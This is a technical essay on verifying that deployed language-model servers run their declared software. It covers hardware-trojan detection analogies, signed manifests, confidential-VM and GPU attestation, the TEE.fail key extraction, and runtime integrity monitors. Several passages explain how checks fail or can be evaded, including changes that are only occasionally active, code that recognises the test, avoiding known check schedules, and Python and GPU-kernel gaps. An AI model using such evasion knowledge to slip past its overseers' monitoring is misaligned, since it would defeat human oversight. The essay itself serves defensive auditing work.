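A functional test feeds inputs to a chip and checks the outputs, so it can find a trojan of this kind only if one of the inputs sets off the trigger. Suppose the trigger is one value of a 64-bit input. A tester trying a billion values every second would need 585 years to get through all of the roughly 18 billion billion possibilities. Some triggers also count events. Jin and Makris describe one that acts only after a rare event has happened 2ᵏ times, where k is the size of the counter in bits. With a 10-bit counter,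 a tester could hit the rare event a thousand times and still see nothing wrong.

Good scores on factory tests are also weak evidence that a chip has no trojan. Engineers derive those tests from the intended design to find faults such as a wire stuck at one value. A test set with 100% coverage of that design may still never exercise circuitry that somebody else added. Language model benchmarks have the same gap, because people write them to test the abilities they expect a model to have.

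### Fingerprints from power and timing

A dormant trojan is still a physical circuit, so it draws a little power and may slow nearby signals. Power use and timing are side channels, which are physical traces of a computation other than its output. A tester can compare them with those of a known-good chip.

The known-good chips come from the same production run. The tester runs a fixed set of inputs on a sample of chips, records the readings, and then takes those chips apart to confirm that they match the design. Their readings become the fingerprint, the range expected from a genuine chip. The tester then runs the same inputs on every other chip and rejects any whose readings fall too far outside that range.

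Agrawal and colleagues (2007) tested this idea with power use. According to Jin and Makris, they added trojans to encryption circuits and simulated the differences that manufacturing causes between chips. The trojans took up between 0.01% and 1.4% of the main circuit's area. A simple comparison of power use failed because the trojans' share of the total was too small. The researchers then used the Karhunen–Loève expansion, a statistical method that splits the readings into separate patterns of variation. For example, if genuine chips differ by 5% in total power and a trojan adds 0.1%, comparing totals won't reveal the trojan. But if most of the 5% comes from some chips drawing more power throughout the test, the tester can separate out that shared pattern, and the 0.1% may stand out in what remains.

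Jin and Makris judged that the method works when the trojan is fairly large and the chips are fairly uniform. They doubted that it would work on newer chips, whose properties could vary by up to 7.5% in either direction. Their own approach measures signal delays along thousands of paths instead of taking one reading for the whole chip. An extra gate that makes up 0.13% of a chip can add a noticeable delay to its path. They simulated 990 genuine encryption chips and 800 with trojans, all with that 7.5% variation, and recorded 10,432 delays for each.

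The method detected every trojan that altered a signal. The fourth type tested was a counter that only read a signal, and the method needed more development to detect this type, even though the counter took up almost six times the area of the others. Detection therefore depends less on the size of a change than on how much it disturbs what the tester measures. An activation edit might be easy to detect at the layer where someone makes it and very hard to detect in the final text.

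*Experimental Analysis of a Ring Oscillator Network for Hardware Trojan Detection* gives some reassurance that detection can work on real chips, which are messier than simulated ones. It reports detecting stealthy trojans on 40 manufactured chips despite process variation and background noise. The method relies on sensors built into the chip to detect small disturbances in its power supply, so the designer has to plan for it before the chip is made.

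### Photographing four generations of chips

The most direct check is to look at the chip. Puschner, Moos and colleagues did this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) with chips from four generations of technology, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres to reflect the shrinking size of their parts.

The researchers had real chips and their design files, but could not add trojans to finished chips. Instead, one team altered the design files in ten places per chip so that they no longer matched the chips. A second team had to find the differences without knowing exactly what to look for or where, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The team ground and etched away the back of each chip and photographed the exposed layer with an electron microscope. Software then compared the pictures with the design for each logic cell, one of the small standard circuits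 from which engineers assemble a chip.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes, including every cell placed where the design had only filler. The three it missed were all on the smallest chip, and each replaced one kind of logic cell with another.

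The 517 false alarms amount to a false-positive rate of about 0.015%, but real changes were so rare that only about one flag in fifteen was correct, and only about one in fifty on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms. Puschner and colleagues expect cleaner images and better software to improve the results, which were already good on the 65-nanometre chip.

Imaging also destroys the chip, so a clean result applies only to that specimen, and the buyer has to assume the rest of the batch is the same. Detection is still needed even when designers try to prevent trojans. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025), 23 designers in four teams tried to make chip layouts resistant to trojans, and even the most optimised layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

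### When the reference is corrupt

All of these comparisons need a reference, which may also be corrupt. Puschner and colleagues used a design file that they already knew to be accurate. If a buyer's design file had been tampered with, a chip made from it would still match.

The classic account of this problem is Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into instructions that a machine can run. Thompson showed that a compiler could insert a hidden change into the programs it builds, including new copies of itself, even when all the source code is clean. Rebuilding the compiler from that source does not help, because the corrupt compiler does the rebuilding. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes his conclusion that no amount of checking source code protects anyone from untrusted code, and that such changes get harder to detect at lower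 levels, down to the instructions built into a chip.

David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation (2009) offers a partial answer, called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second compiler from an unrelated source:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new program, which should behave as the source code specifies.
2. Use this new program to compile the same source code again.
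3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler. If the suspect is what its source code produces when it compiles itself, the two should be identical, bit for bit.

The second compiler may be slow or faulty, as long as it handles this source code correctly and does not contain the same hidden change. To avoid detection, an intruder would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. But a match proves only that the program corresponds to its source code, which might itself be harmful. The method also needs compilers that produce identical output every time from the same source code.

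Model operators can easily end up with a corrupt reference. If a company checks its live servers against a reference machine but installs the same software package on both, any unwanted change in the package will be on both machines, and the check will miss it. Running the same model on a second serving engine, written by a different team, would apply Wheeler's idea. The protection would still be incomplete, because different engines often depend on the same chip maker's libraries, and their results seldom match to the last digit.

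### Five questions for any check

These studies suggest five things to ask about any method that is supposed to show that a model is running as declared.

1. *Is the checker independent of what it checks?* A script that runs inside the serving program and lists the attached hooks gets its information from the program under suspicion. A checker in a layer underneath the operating system is better placed, and one on separate hardware better still. Independence also depends on people. If the same engineer can change both the service and the checker, a separate machine gives little protection against that engineer.

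2. *Who vouches for the reference?* There should be a named person or organisation, and an account of how they know. Copilot took its "known good" digests from a running kernel that its designers assumed to be clean, so a rootkit that was already there would have become part of the standard. An operator who records a server's normal activations on its first day in service makes the same assumption.

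3. *Is the tampering larger than benign variation?* A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, and both depend on how much correct runs differ from each other. The number of things to check matters too. If a service gave a million answers a day and a check had the same false-positive rate as the imaging study, it would flag about 150 correct answers daily, and somebody would have to investigate them.

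4. *Does the check cover the time after it is made?* An inspection at launch describes the launch. Repeated checks leave gaps: if an instantaneous check runs every 30 seconds, a change that lasts 5 seconds at a random moment has a one-in-six chance of being there when the check runs. A model can finish a short answer in 5 seconds. Somebody who knew the schedule could avoid the check altogether, which is why Petroni and colleagues suggest making the intervals random.

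5. *Would it catch a change that is only occasionally active?* A change can be present all day and affect one request in ten thousand. Inspecting the code can find it at any time, while testing the answers works only if the test includes an affected request. The change may also respond to the test itself. Wang and colleagues realised that a rootkit could recognise GhostBuster and show it the complete list, so they built a version that runs inside every program on the computer, including the antivirus scanner. Test requests to a model should likewise be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones.

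A method can do well on one question and badly on another. Imaging a chip relies very little on the factory and would reveal a trojan that had never been active, but it provides no evidence about the other chips in the batch. Copilot repeats its check all day but covers only a small part of the machine. An operator will probably need several methods and should choose ones with different weaknesses.

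### Where the comparison fails

A chip's circuits do not change after it leaves the factory, and most of a kernel's code stays the same between updates, but a model's serving stack may change every week. Every legitimate change makes the old reference wrong. Wang and colleagues saw this weakness in cross-time comparison, and it is worse for model servers. Unless someone updates the reference with each release, either the check will raise constant false alarms or people will stop using it.

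In other ways the defender of a model is better off. A chip buyer cannot copy a suspect chip exactly and has to destroy it to see inside, but an operator can copy a model's weights exactly, save a user's request, and rerun it on another machine as often as necessary. GhostBuster's virtual-machine test, where both scans covered the same disk, gives some idea of how much this could reduce false alarms. Operators can also make harmless test edits to a model on a private server and measure how many a check detects, whereas Puschner and colleagues had to alter the designs because they could not alter the chips.

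The variation also has a different source. Genuine chips differ because no factory makes every transistor alike, and neither the buyer nor the designer can remove those differences afterwards. With a model, rounding can make two correct runs differ, and it depends on the chip, the software and sometimes the other requests the server is handling. So a fingerprint recorded under light load may not match a correct run on the same machine under heavy load. But much of this variation comes from engineering choices, and an operator willing to give up some speed can reduce it.

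## Declaring what should run and attesting it at launch

Each release of a model server needs a new reference, starting with a written declaration of what the release contains. This declaration is usually a manifest, a list of components with a digest of each, which the operator signs. Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The check fails if somebody alters the list after it is signed.

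To prove that its servers follow a published manifest, an operator needs attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a statement of the software it measured and a remote party verifies that statement. Together, the manifest and attestation can show an outsider that a server started with the software its operator declared, but not that the software is harmless.

### What a manifest should list

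Camargo proposes a deployment manifest made of six digests:

M = {H(θ), H(x_sys), H(G), H(A), H(I), H(S)}

H stands for the digest of whatever is in the brackets. In order, the entries cover the weights, the system prompt, the retrieval settings, the activation interventions, the logit-processing rules and the sampler. Camargo's separate formula for a signed statement adds the serving code and a timestamp. The operator would not have to publish the policies themselves. An authorised auditor could use the digests to check whether a system had changed between evaluation and public use.

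Neither formula has a separate entry for the computation graph, the tokenizer or adapters, though a change to any of these can alter a model's answers. A fuller manifest would look something like this:

| Component | What it does | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's arithmetic | A digest of every file |
| Computation graph | Sets the operations performed with the weights | A digest |
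| Tokenizer | Splits text into numbered tokens | A digest of the vocabulary and the splitting rules |
| Adapters | Add small sets of extra weights to the main ones | A digest of each, or a statement that there are none |
| Hook configuration | Sets which code can read or change activations, and where | Digests of the code and its settings, and whether a request can override them |
| Logit rules and sampler | Turn the model's scores into a chosen token | The settings, and a digest of any custom code |
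| Serving code | Runs all of the above | A digest of the complete software image |
| System prompt and retrieval settings | Add text before the first layer | A digest of each |

The hook configuration needs the most care. With IBM's plug-in for vLLM, a request can override the settings in the configuration file, so a digest of the file would match even when an answer had received a different edit. The manifest therefore has to state what a request may change, and the serving code has to enforce those limits. An operator who uses no hooks should declare that too, because a checker can test that claim.

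In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) provide a small program that checks a signed manifest before a model loads. It confirms the signature, recomputes the digest of every model file, and refuses to continue if a file is missing, altered or not listed in the manifest. Refusing unlisted files matters because an extra adapter can change a model's behaviour even when the model's own weights are correct. They tested the program on the complete files of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a large open model. It accepted the approved copy, rejected a copy with six altered blocks of weights, and identified exactly those six.

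Fogel and colleagues also list what the program cannot detect. It would accept files that were malicious when they were signed, and anything signed after an intruder took over the signing or build system. It would also miss changes to the running model after the check, which only runtime checks can find. If the program runs on the server it is checking, it is not independent of that server, so the hardware has to attest it.

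### Measuring a confidential virtual machine

Cloud companies usually run many virtual machines on one physical computer. Each behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware among them, can normally read and change everything inside each one, and so can an administrator or intruder who controls the hypervisor.

A confidential virtual machine removes most of that power. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, in which the processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. The hypervisor can still pause the machine or switch it off, but the hardware detects the change if it swaps memory pages or restores old data. Intel's equivalent is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

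Before the virtual machine's operating system starts, a secure part of the processor measures what it is about to run. According to Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, the launch measurement covers the firmware (the low-level software that starts a machine), the kernel, the initial file system and the ordinary programs above them. Many systems do this in stages, with each stage measuring the next one before starting it. A protected register combines the results:

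R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(c))

Here c is the next component and ‖ means joining two values end to end. If somebody replaces the kernel, its digest changes, which changes the register's value and every later value. A malicious kernel cannot undo this, because software can only add to the register. To get back to the expected value, it would have to find an input that produces a chosen digest, which nobody can do in practice.

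The machine then signs a report containing the measurement. On AMD machines, the signing key derives from fuses that AMD set when it made the chip. On Intel machines, a separate protected program signs the report with a key backed by Intel's certificates, and Intel calls the signed report a quote. The remote party checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, then compares the measurement with the value expected for the approved image.

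Weights seldom belong in that image, since they may be hundreds of gigabytes and the operator may want to update them separately. The image can instead contain a program like the one Fogel and colleagues wrote, together with the public key for checking manifests. The launch measurement then covers the program, which in turn checks the weights. If somebody removes the program or swaps the key, the measurement no longer matches.

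### The GPU's identity and its 64 records

Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors, or GPUs, so a confidential virtual machine must also verify that the GPU it is connected to is genuine. NVIDIA has published little detail about how this works on its H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked it out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, partly by intercepting traffic between the GPU and its driver, the software that controls it.

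1. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. The key never leaves the chip.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its own firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
3. A checking program inside the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates leading from the attestation key to NVIDIA. It substitutes its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA's online service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
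4. The program obtains a report that the GPU has signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a digest of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and a block of data identifying the driver and firmware versions.
5. The program downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares every record with them. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.
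6. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) adds that the checking program first sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used once, which the GPU must include in the signed report. Without the nonce, someone could record a good report and present it later.

These checks matter more if a server must pass them to get something it needs. In Schambach and colleagues' design, a separate attestation service holds the keys that decrypt the application's data. The service runs in its own TEE, which the user attests before trusting the service with a policy. It releases the keys only after verifying the virtual machine, the GPU and finally a digest of the AI application. If the weights are stored encrypted, a server that fails these checks can't decrypt them to run the model.

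The user's software can refuse to send a prompt to a server that has not passed attestation. This works for open models, whose weights cannot be withheld because anyone can download them. Under the C8s design, a server creates the key for its encrypted connection inside the TEE, and the attestation report includes that key. A user who checks the report therefore knows that they are connected to the machine that passed attestation.

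### Which report covers the serving code

A valid GPU report shows that the chip is genuine and that its firmware, configuration and driver version match NVIDIA's reference values. It does not show that a provider's model is running untouched, because the code that decides what arithmetic to send to the GPU runs in the virtual machine, and an activation hook is part of that code. If the serving code steered every answer, the GPU would carry out the extra additions and produce the same 64 records as before.

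| Part of the system | GPU report | Virtual machine's launch measurement |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware and configuration | Covered | Not covered |
| GPU driver | Version identified | Covered if it is in the image |
| Serving code and any hooks built into it | Not covered | Covered if they are in the image |
| Weights, adapters and settings loaded later | Not covered | Covered only if measured code checks them |
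| Activations during a request | Not covered | Not covered |

A customer should therefore ask for both reports and evidence that they come from the same machine. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine has all the privileges needed to configure the GPU, so anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's integrity.

The contents of the image also matter. Schambach and colleagues note that the administrators of a cluster (a group of machines managed together) can often enter a confidential virtual machine with their ordinary management tools. Encryption keeps out the hypervisor but not an administrator using a management tool inside the machine, and the launch measurement is still correct because the tool was in the approved image. Their design gives the keys only to the measured application and disables the kernel's memory dumps. In C8s, each node rejects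 any software package whose digest is missing from a signed list, even if the cluster's central controller orders the node to run it.

All these comparisons also rely on the manufacturers. NVIDIA makes the GPU, writes its closed firmware, signs the certificates and publishes the reference values. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from outside the protected area, confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned data. They asked NVIDIA what those registers do. They also found that some control information between the processor and the GPU travelled unencrypted, and reported this to NVIDIA. These findings don't show that the GPU's report is wrong, but few outsiders can check it.

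### When the approved image is malicious

Suppose an engineer adds a few lines to the sorting assistant's serving code so that the assistant approves fewer applications. The build system packages the code, the release system signs it, and the manifest lists the new digest. Every server then starts the new image. The measurement matches the manifest, the signatures are valid, and the attestation service releases the keys. Attestation has worked correctly, because the servers are running exactly what the operator declared.

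The AMD primer by Asad and colleagues describes a measurement as "identity, not behavior". *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) likewise warns that attestation can verify that the intended software is running but cannot guarantee that it has no backdoors. Camargo applies the point to policy, arguing that hardware could confirm that a service used its declared steering policy, but people would still have to judge whether the policy was fair or lawful. Anthropic's hidden safeguard for Claude Fable 5 would have passed attestation because the company had approved it.

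Reproducible builds address part of the problem. If the same source code always builds into a bit-for-bit identical image, an outsider can rebuild the image and compare digests. If the digests match, a reviewer who has read the source knows that the servers measured an image built from it. Somebody still has to read the source and notice any tampering, and a corrupt compiler could insert a change that is not in the source, as Thompson showed.

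Two-person approval makes it harder for one engineer to get a change signed. It has to be a technical condition of signing, because people can bypass a review, as somebody did at xAI. If the release system requires approvals from two people's separate keys before it signs an image, an engineer who skips the review has only an unsigned image, which no server will accept. The second person may still approve a change without reading it carefully, and the rule does not protect customers from a change that the whole company wants.

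Public logs are aimed at that last case. An operator records the digest of every release in an append-only log that anyone can read. Each addition changes a digest that covers the whole history, so outsiders who saved earlier digests can detect if an entry has been removed or altered. The user's software refuses any server whose measurement is not in the log. An operator could still release a malicious image, but doing so would leave permanent public evidence, and the operator could not secretly give one customer a special version.

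Microsoft has built a service like this, which IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) describes as a way for third parties to validate where deployed software came from. The service runs on a framework that uses TEEs. A log of digests alone is of limited use because a digest does not show what an image does. The blog post *Transparency has value* treats publishing the binary (the compiled program) as the bare minimum, since people can then extract its measurement and analyse the program. But most people cannot learn much from a binary, so publishing the source code would let many more take part in the analysis.

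### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has combined most of these measures in Private Cloud Compute, a consumer service introduced in 2024 that handles requests too demanding for the model on a user's Apple device. Apple's original description, *Private Cloud Compute*, explains that outsiders usually cannot verify a cloud provider's promises. For example, a provider might promise not to keep certain data and then release an update that accidentally records it, and no researcher could tell. Providers also tend to keep the details of their serving software secret.

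Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the service: stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged runtime access, non-targetability and verifiable transparency. Their purpose is privacy, but several would also help against tampering. If administrators have no privileged access to a running server, they cannot use such access to attach a hook. Non-targetability means that an attacker should not be able to single out one user's requests without a much broader attack on the system, which would make it harder to deliver an edit aimed at one person.

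Apple committed to recording the measurement of all production software in an append-only log and publishing every image for inspection. Researchers can compare the published image with the logged measurement, study it with Apple's tools, and claim a reward for important findings. Apple may publish an image up to 90 days after its log entry. The log would preserve the evidence, but a server could answer users for weeks with software that nobody outside Apple had been able to examine.

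The service originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's own data centres. It now also runs on Google Cloud, with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors that support TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) dates the announcement of this change to June 8, 2026. Apple doesn't own the Google Cloud machines, so it has to protect its service from the company that does.

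In addition to using confidential virtual machines, Apple requires that outsiders be able to verify all the software from the firmware and the host's operating system up to the application. An append-only ledger lists every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the service. Where a compromised component could leak user data, software attestation must rely on at least two roots of trust (the hardware on which a chain of signatures depends) from independent vendors, so one manufacturer's leaked key should not be enough to fake an attestation. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. The service also restarts shared inference software after a short time, which would limit how long an unauthorised change in a running copy could last.

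Google's side of the system is partly open source. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, by Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), describes a host software stack that the companies built for outside inspection. That addresses the weakness of publishing only binaries, at least for this layer.

Apple wrote in June that the Google Cloud version would move towards the full set of protections during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple's own servers would continue alongside it, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year. The design documents describe the finished system, so an auditor should ask which protections were active on the date in question.

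Outside researchers have also tested Private Cloud Compute. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private*, reports that a security researcher received a $150,000 reward for finding a flaw in it. The reward suggests that access for researchers works as Apple intended, but the flaw shows that a system with all these layers can still have a serious fault that its designers missed. Ernst & Young has separately examined the controls over how Apple provisions the service, and Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) contains the results for the year to April 2026. Such an audit can cover company procedures that measurements can't, but the public has to trust the auditor's findings.

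The main rival is Google's Private AI Compute, which Yagnik (2025) announced in *Private AI Compute* on November 11, 2025. It runs Gemini models in Google's cloud and promises privacy comparable to on-device processing. At launch, outsiders had to rely mainly on an external auditor. Google's technical brief said the auditor had validated the design and that further transparency and attestation would follow. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), reports spending 21 person-days on the architecture, 20 on cryptography and attestation between components, and 44 on a group of components that included the transparency log. But one firm's review covers only the system as it was at the time, whereas a public log lets other people check later releases.

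Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced in September that the service would also store protected memory on the server for use across a person's devices. Anything the model retrieves from this memory can affect its answers, so a complete manifest would have to cover the code that selects retrieved content and inserts it.

### The price in speed

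Confidential computing slows a model down by an amount that depends heavily on the software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with protection on and then off, keeping the disks, model and GPUs the same.

| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
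| One GPU, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving software without the right settings | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The arithmetic runs at almost full speed. The delay comes from encrypted communication. Sending a job from the main processor to the GPU takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a test that imitated the generation of one token, the processor sent about 181 small jobs, and protection raised the time for the step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it as one job, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Traffic between GPUs adds a separate delay, which explains why eight GPUs slow down more than four.

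They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, and did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes. Schambach and colleagues found a much larger loss of throughput on an older H200 GPU. With a small Llama model, protection reduced throughput by 63% when the server handled one request at a time and by 35% when it handled 64 together. The hardware and software were different, so the two sets of figures do not contradict each other. A fixed overhead per step would also have the largest effect on a small model handling few requests at once. An operator should measure the overhead on its own system rather than assume it will be 1%.

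Confidential mode limits what the defender can observe. Asad and Grunseid report that it disables detailed timing and profiling on the GPU because those tools could leak protected data. It also blocks outside devices from reading the virtual machine's memory. A separate observer like the Copilot card could read only encrypted data, so the operator has to build any runtime monitor into the measured image.

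### TEE.fail and physical access

Everything so far depends on the signing keys staying inside the hardware. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that somebody with physical access to the machine can extract them. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they obtained attestation keys from machines that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could then run GPU workloads without any TEE protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation.

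Intel and AMD both responded on October 28, 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to last because Intel told them that a software update could not fix it in current processors.

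The companies' position matches what they have promised. According to the AMD primer by Asad and colleagues, the design treats whoever runs the hypervisor as untrusted, but whoever physically holds the running machine as trusted. In a commercial cloud, both are usually the same company. A model developer that rents servers may find this acceptable, because it mainly fears remote intruders and individual cloud administrators, and a large data centre has guards and locked cages. A customer who suspects the company that owns the machines is in a much weaker position, because that company could open a server in private and forge a report that looks the same as a genuine one.

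Tom's Hardware describes research presented in 2026 in which a malicious cloud host could forge AMD attestation reports without physical access to the hardware. Verifiers should therefore check the firmware version in a report as well as its signature, and reject versions with known flaws.

Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some services have begun to adopt against physical attacks. The first is to verify a machine's location, so that users can confirm it is in a secure cloud facility before trusting its report. The second, stricter defence is to list individual processors known to be in secure places and refuse all others, even if their attestations look good. Apple's hardware ledger could support a similar check. Either defence would stop a stranger from using keys taken from a machine at home to pose as a secure data centre. Both would help much less if the suspect owned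 the data centre, because the machine would be in the stated location.

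## Checking the runtime after launch

Even a genuine attestation report from a secure data centre covers only the software that a machine loaded at launch, as Asad and Grunseid note. A model server may then run for weeks. In that time it can load a library when a request first needs it, import another Python module, add a module to the operating system's kernel, or compile new programs for the GPU. If the server launches on Monday and an engineer attaches an unapproved plug-in on Wednesday, a report signed on Thursday still contains Monday's measurement, which matches the manifest.

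Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. It can last for weeks, or for the fraction of a second between computing a file's digest and running the file. Closing the gap requires checking each new piece of software as it arrives and rechecking what is already in memory. Researchers have built tools that do some of this checking for ordinary programs, GPU programs and weights.

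### Linux's list of files

The oldest of these tools is built into Linux. Researchers proposed the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) in 2004, and the Linux kernel documentation's *ima policy* describes it as a list of digests of the executables and other sensitive files that a running system loads. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* explains how the list works:

1. A program tries to open or run a file, and the kernel compares the request with a policy, which is a set of rules about what to measure.
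2. If a rule applies, the kernel computes a digest of the file's contents and adds it to a log.
3. The kernel also adds the digest to a register in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). As with the launch registers, software can only add to it.
4. A verifier on another machine asks for the log and a signed copy of the register. It recomputes the register from the log, which exposes any deleted or altered entry, and compares the digests with its approved list.

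IMA can also refuse to open a file that has the wrong digest or an invalid signature.

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) combined IMA with Keylime, an open-source program that regularly requests and verifies the reports. Keylime could detect a violation in under a second and then revoke the server's network and disk keys, cutting the server off from everything else. IMA added no noticeable time to a test that opened and ran a very large number of files.

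The policy in that test covered every file the system executed and every file the administrator's account read. The second rule matters for model servers because much serving software is written in Python. A program called an interpreter reads a Python file and carries out its instructions, so a policy that covers only executed files may record the interpreter and miss the server's own code.

IMA measures a file when a program first opens it, and later changes to memory are outside its documented scope. By default, IMA does not log the same digest twice. The log can therefore show that a server has used a plug-in since starting, but not whether the plug-in is still running. IMA records a violation if one program opens a file for writing while another has it open for reading, because the digest may no longer match what the second program reads.

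Running these checks continuously is difficult. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments with Keylime and IMA in which unexpected operating system updates caused false alarms on correct machines. The same experiments revealed five weaknesses that could let an intruder avoid detection. Policies that update automatically reduce these problems, but someone still has to decide which updates to accept.

The main weakness is that the system being measured also does the measuring. The TPM protects entries once they are in the register, but the kernel determines what goes in, so an intruder who controls the kernel could leave a file out. *PDRIMA* (2025) reviews several extensions to IMA, including versions for containers (packaged applications that share one kernel), and finds that they all still depend on a correct kernel.

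### PS-UIE's monitor

A confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware has up to four privilege levels, and software at the highest level can block the lower ones from accessing its memory. In *PS-UIE*, Mao and Chang (2026) use this protection by running Linux at the second level and a small monitor at the highest. The monitor, rather than the Linux kernel, decides which compiled programs and libraries may run.

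Mao and Chang modified the kernel to stop and ask the monitor at three points:

- when it starts a program;
- when it places a file, such as a shared library, in memory as executable code;
- when a program asks to make an existing area of memory executable.

The monitor reads the code from memory, computes a digest, and looks for a matching rule in a signed policy. Each rule specifies a type of event, the file's role, a digest and a decision. If the monitor denies the operation, the kernel cancels it. Policies also carry a version number, so an intruder cannot restore an old one that allowed more.

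Until it has a policy, the monitor only records what runs. A trusted third party compares these first measurements with its own reference values and signs a policy tied to them. This is a better way to set a reference than assuming a new server is clean, though it depends entirely on the third party's values.

The monitor keeps a log in its own protected memory and adds the digest of each record to a register in a virtual TPM, as IMA does with a TPM. To check the server, a verifier sends it a fresh random number. The verifier receives the log, the policy's version, and the register's value signed together with that number, then recomputes the register's value from the log. Linux carries these messages but cannot alter them without the verifier noticing.

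Mao and Chang measured how much longer it took to start programs and load libraries with the policy enforced:

| Operation | Time compared with an unprotected machine |
|---|---|
| Start a program with 4 KB of code | 1.11 times |
| Start a program with 1 MB of code | 9.19 times |
| Load one shared library | 1.71–3.29 times |
| Load 16 shared libraries | 2.54–2.60 times |

A kernel filter speeds up some refusals, but only the monitor can approve code. These delays occur when code loads, so a server that loads its libraries once and then answers requests for days should lose little time overall.

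PS-UIE still relies on the kernel's three interception points to forward every request. Its security analysis assumes they do, but an intruder with full control of the kernel might stop them. PS-UIE also does not check kernel modules, though Mao and Chang describe an earlier system, VMPL-KMI, that checks them from the same top level.

### Python and code generated at run time

In Mao and Chang's list of covered files, "program interpreters" means the loaders that prepare compiled programs to run, not interpreters for languages such as Python. PS-UIE would still check the Python interpreter's own executable and any compiled libraries it loads, but it would treat Python source files as data. Somebody could therefore change the Python part of a serving engine, or add a hook to it, without changing any digest that PS-UIE computes.

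Linux's Integrity Policy Enforcement feature also cannot verify a script passed to an interpreter, according to the kernel documentation. Recent versions of Linux let an interpreter check with the kernel whether a script should run, but developers have to add this check to each interpreter.

PS-UIE is stricter with machine code that a program generates as it runs, through just-in-time compilation. Such code often has no file behind it, and so no approved digest to compare it with. By default, PS-UIE blocks the memory holding this code from becoming executable. This is safer, but it could stop some serving software from working unless the operator turns off the feature or compiles the code in advance.

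The refusal does not cover GPU code. A new GPU program is only data to the main processor, so compiling or loading one would not trigger any of the three checks. An operator can narrow both gaps by putting the Python files and precompiled GPU programs in a read-only image that the launch measurement covers, and by preventing the server from loading code from anywhere else. This slows updates, since even a one-line fix needs a new image and a restart.

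### WarpGuard and GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and is unrelated to the operating system's kernel. One forward pass consists of many GPU kernels, which multiply matrices, add vectors and so on. The main processor chooses each kernel and sets how many threads will run it. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) point out in *WarpGuard* that the GPU's software does not verify that the kernel it receives is the intended one.

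WarpGuard first uses a clean copy of the application to record a digest of every GPU kernel, the permitted routes through each kernel's code, and a policy for every call site (a place in the main program that launches a kernel). The policy lists which kernels may run from that site and with what launch settings. When the application runs, WarpGuard intercepts each launch and sends the kernel's digest, launch settings and call site to a verifier.

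The call site matters because checking only against a list of approved digests would allow any approved kernel to run at any call site. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of a robot that carries several legitimate models. If someone replaced its obstacle detector with a model for another task, every digest would still be on the list, but the robot might stop reporting obstacles.

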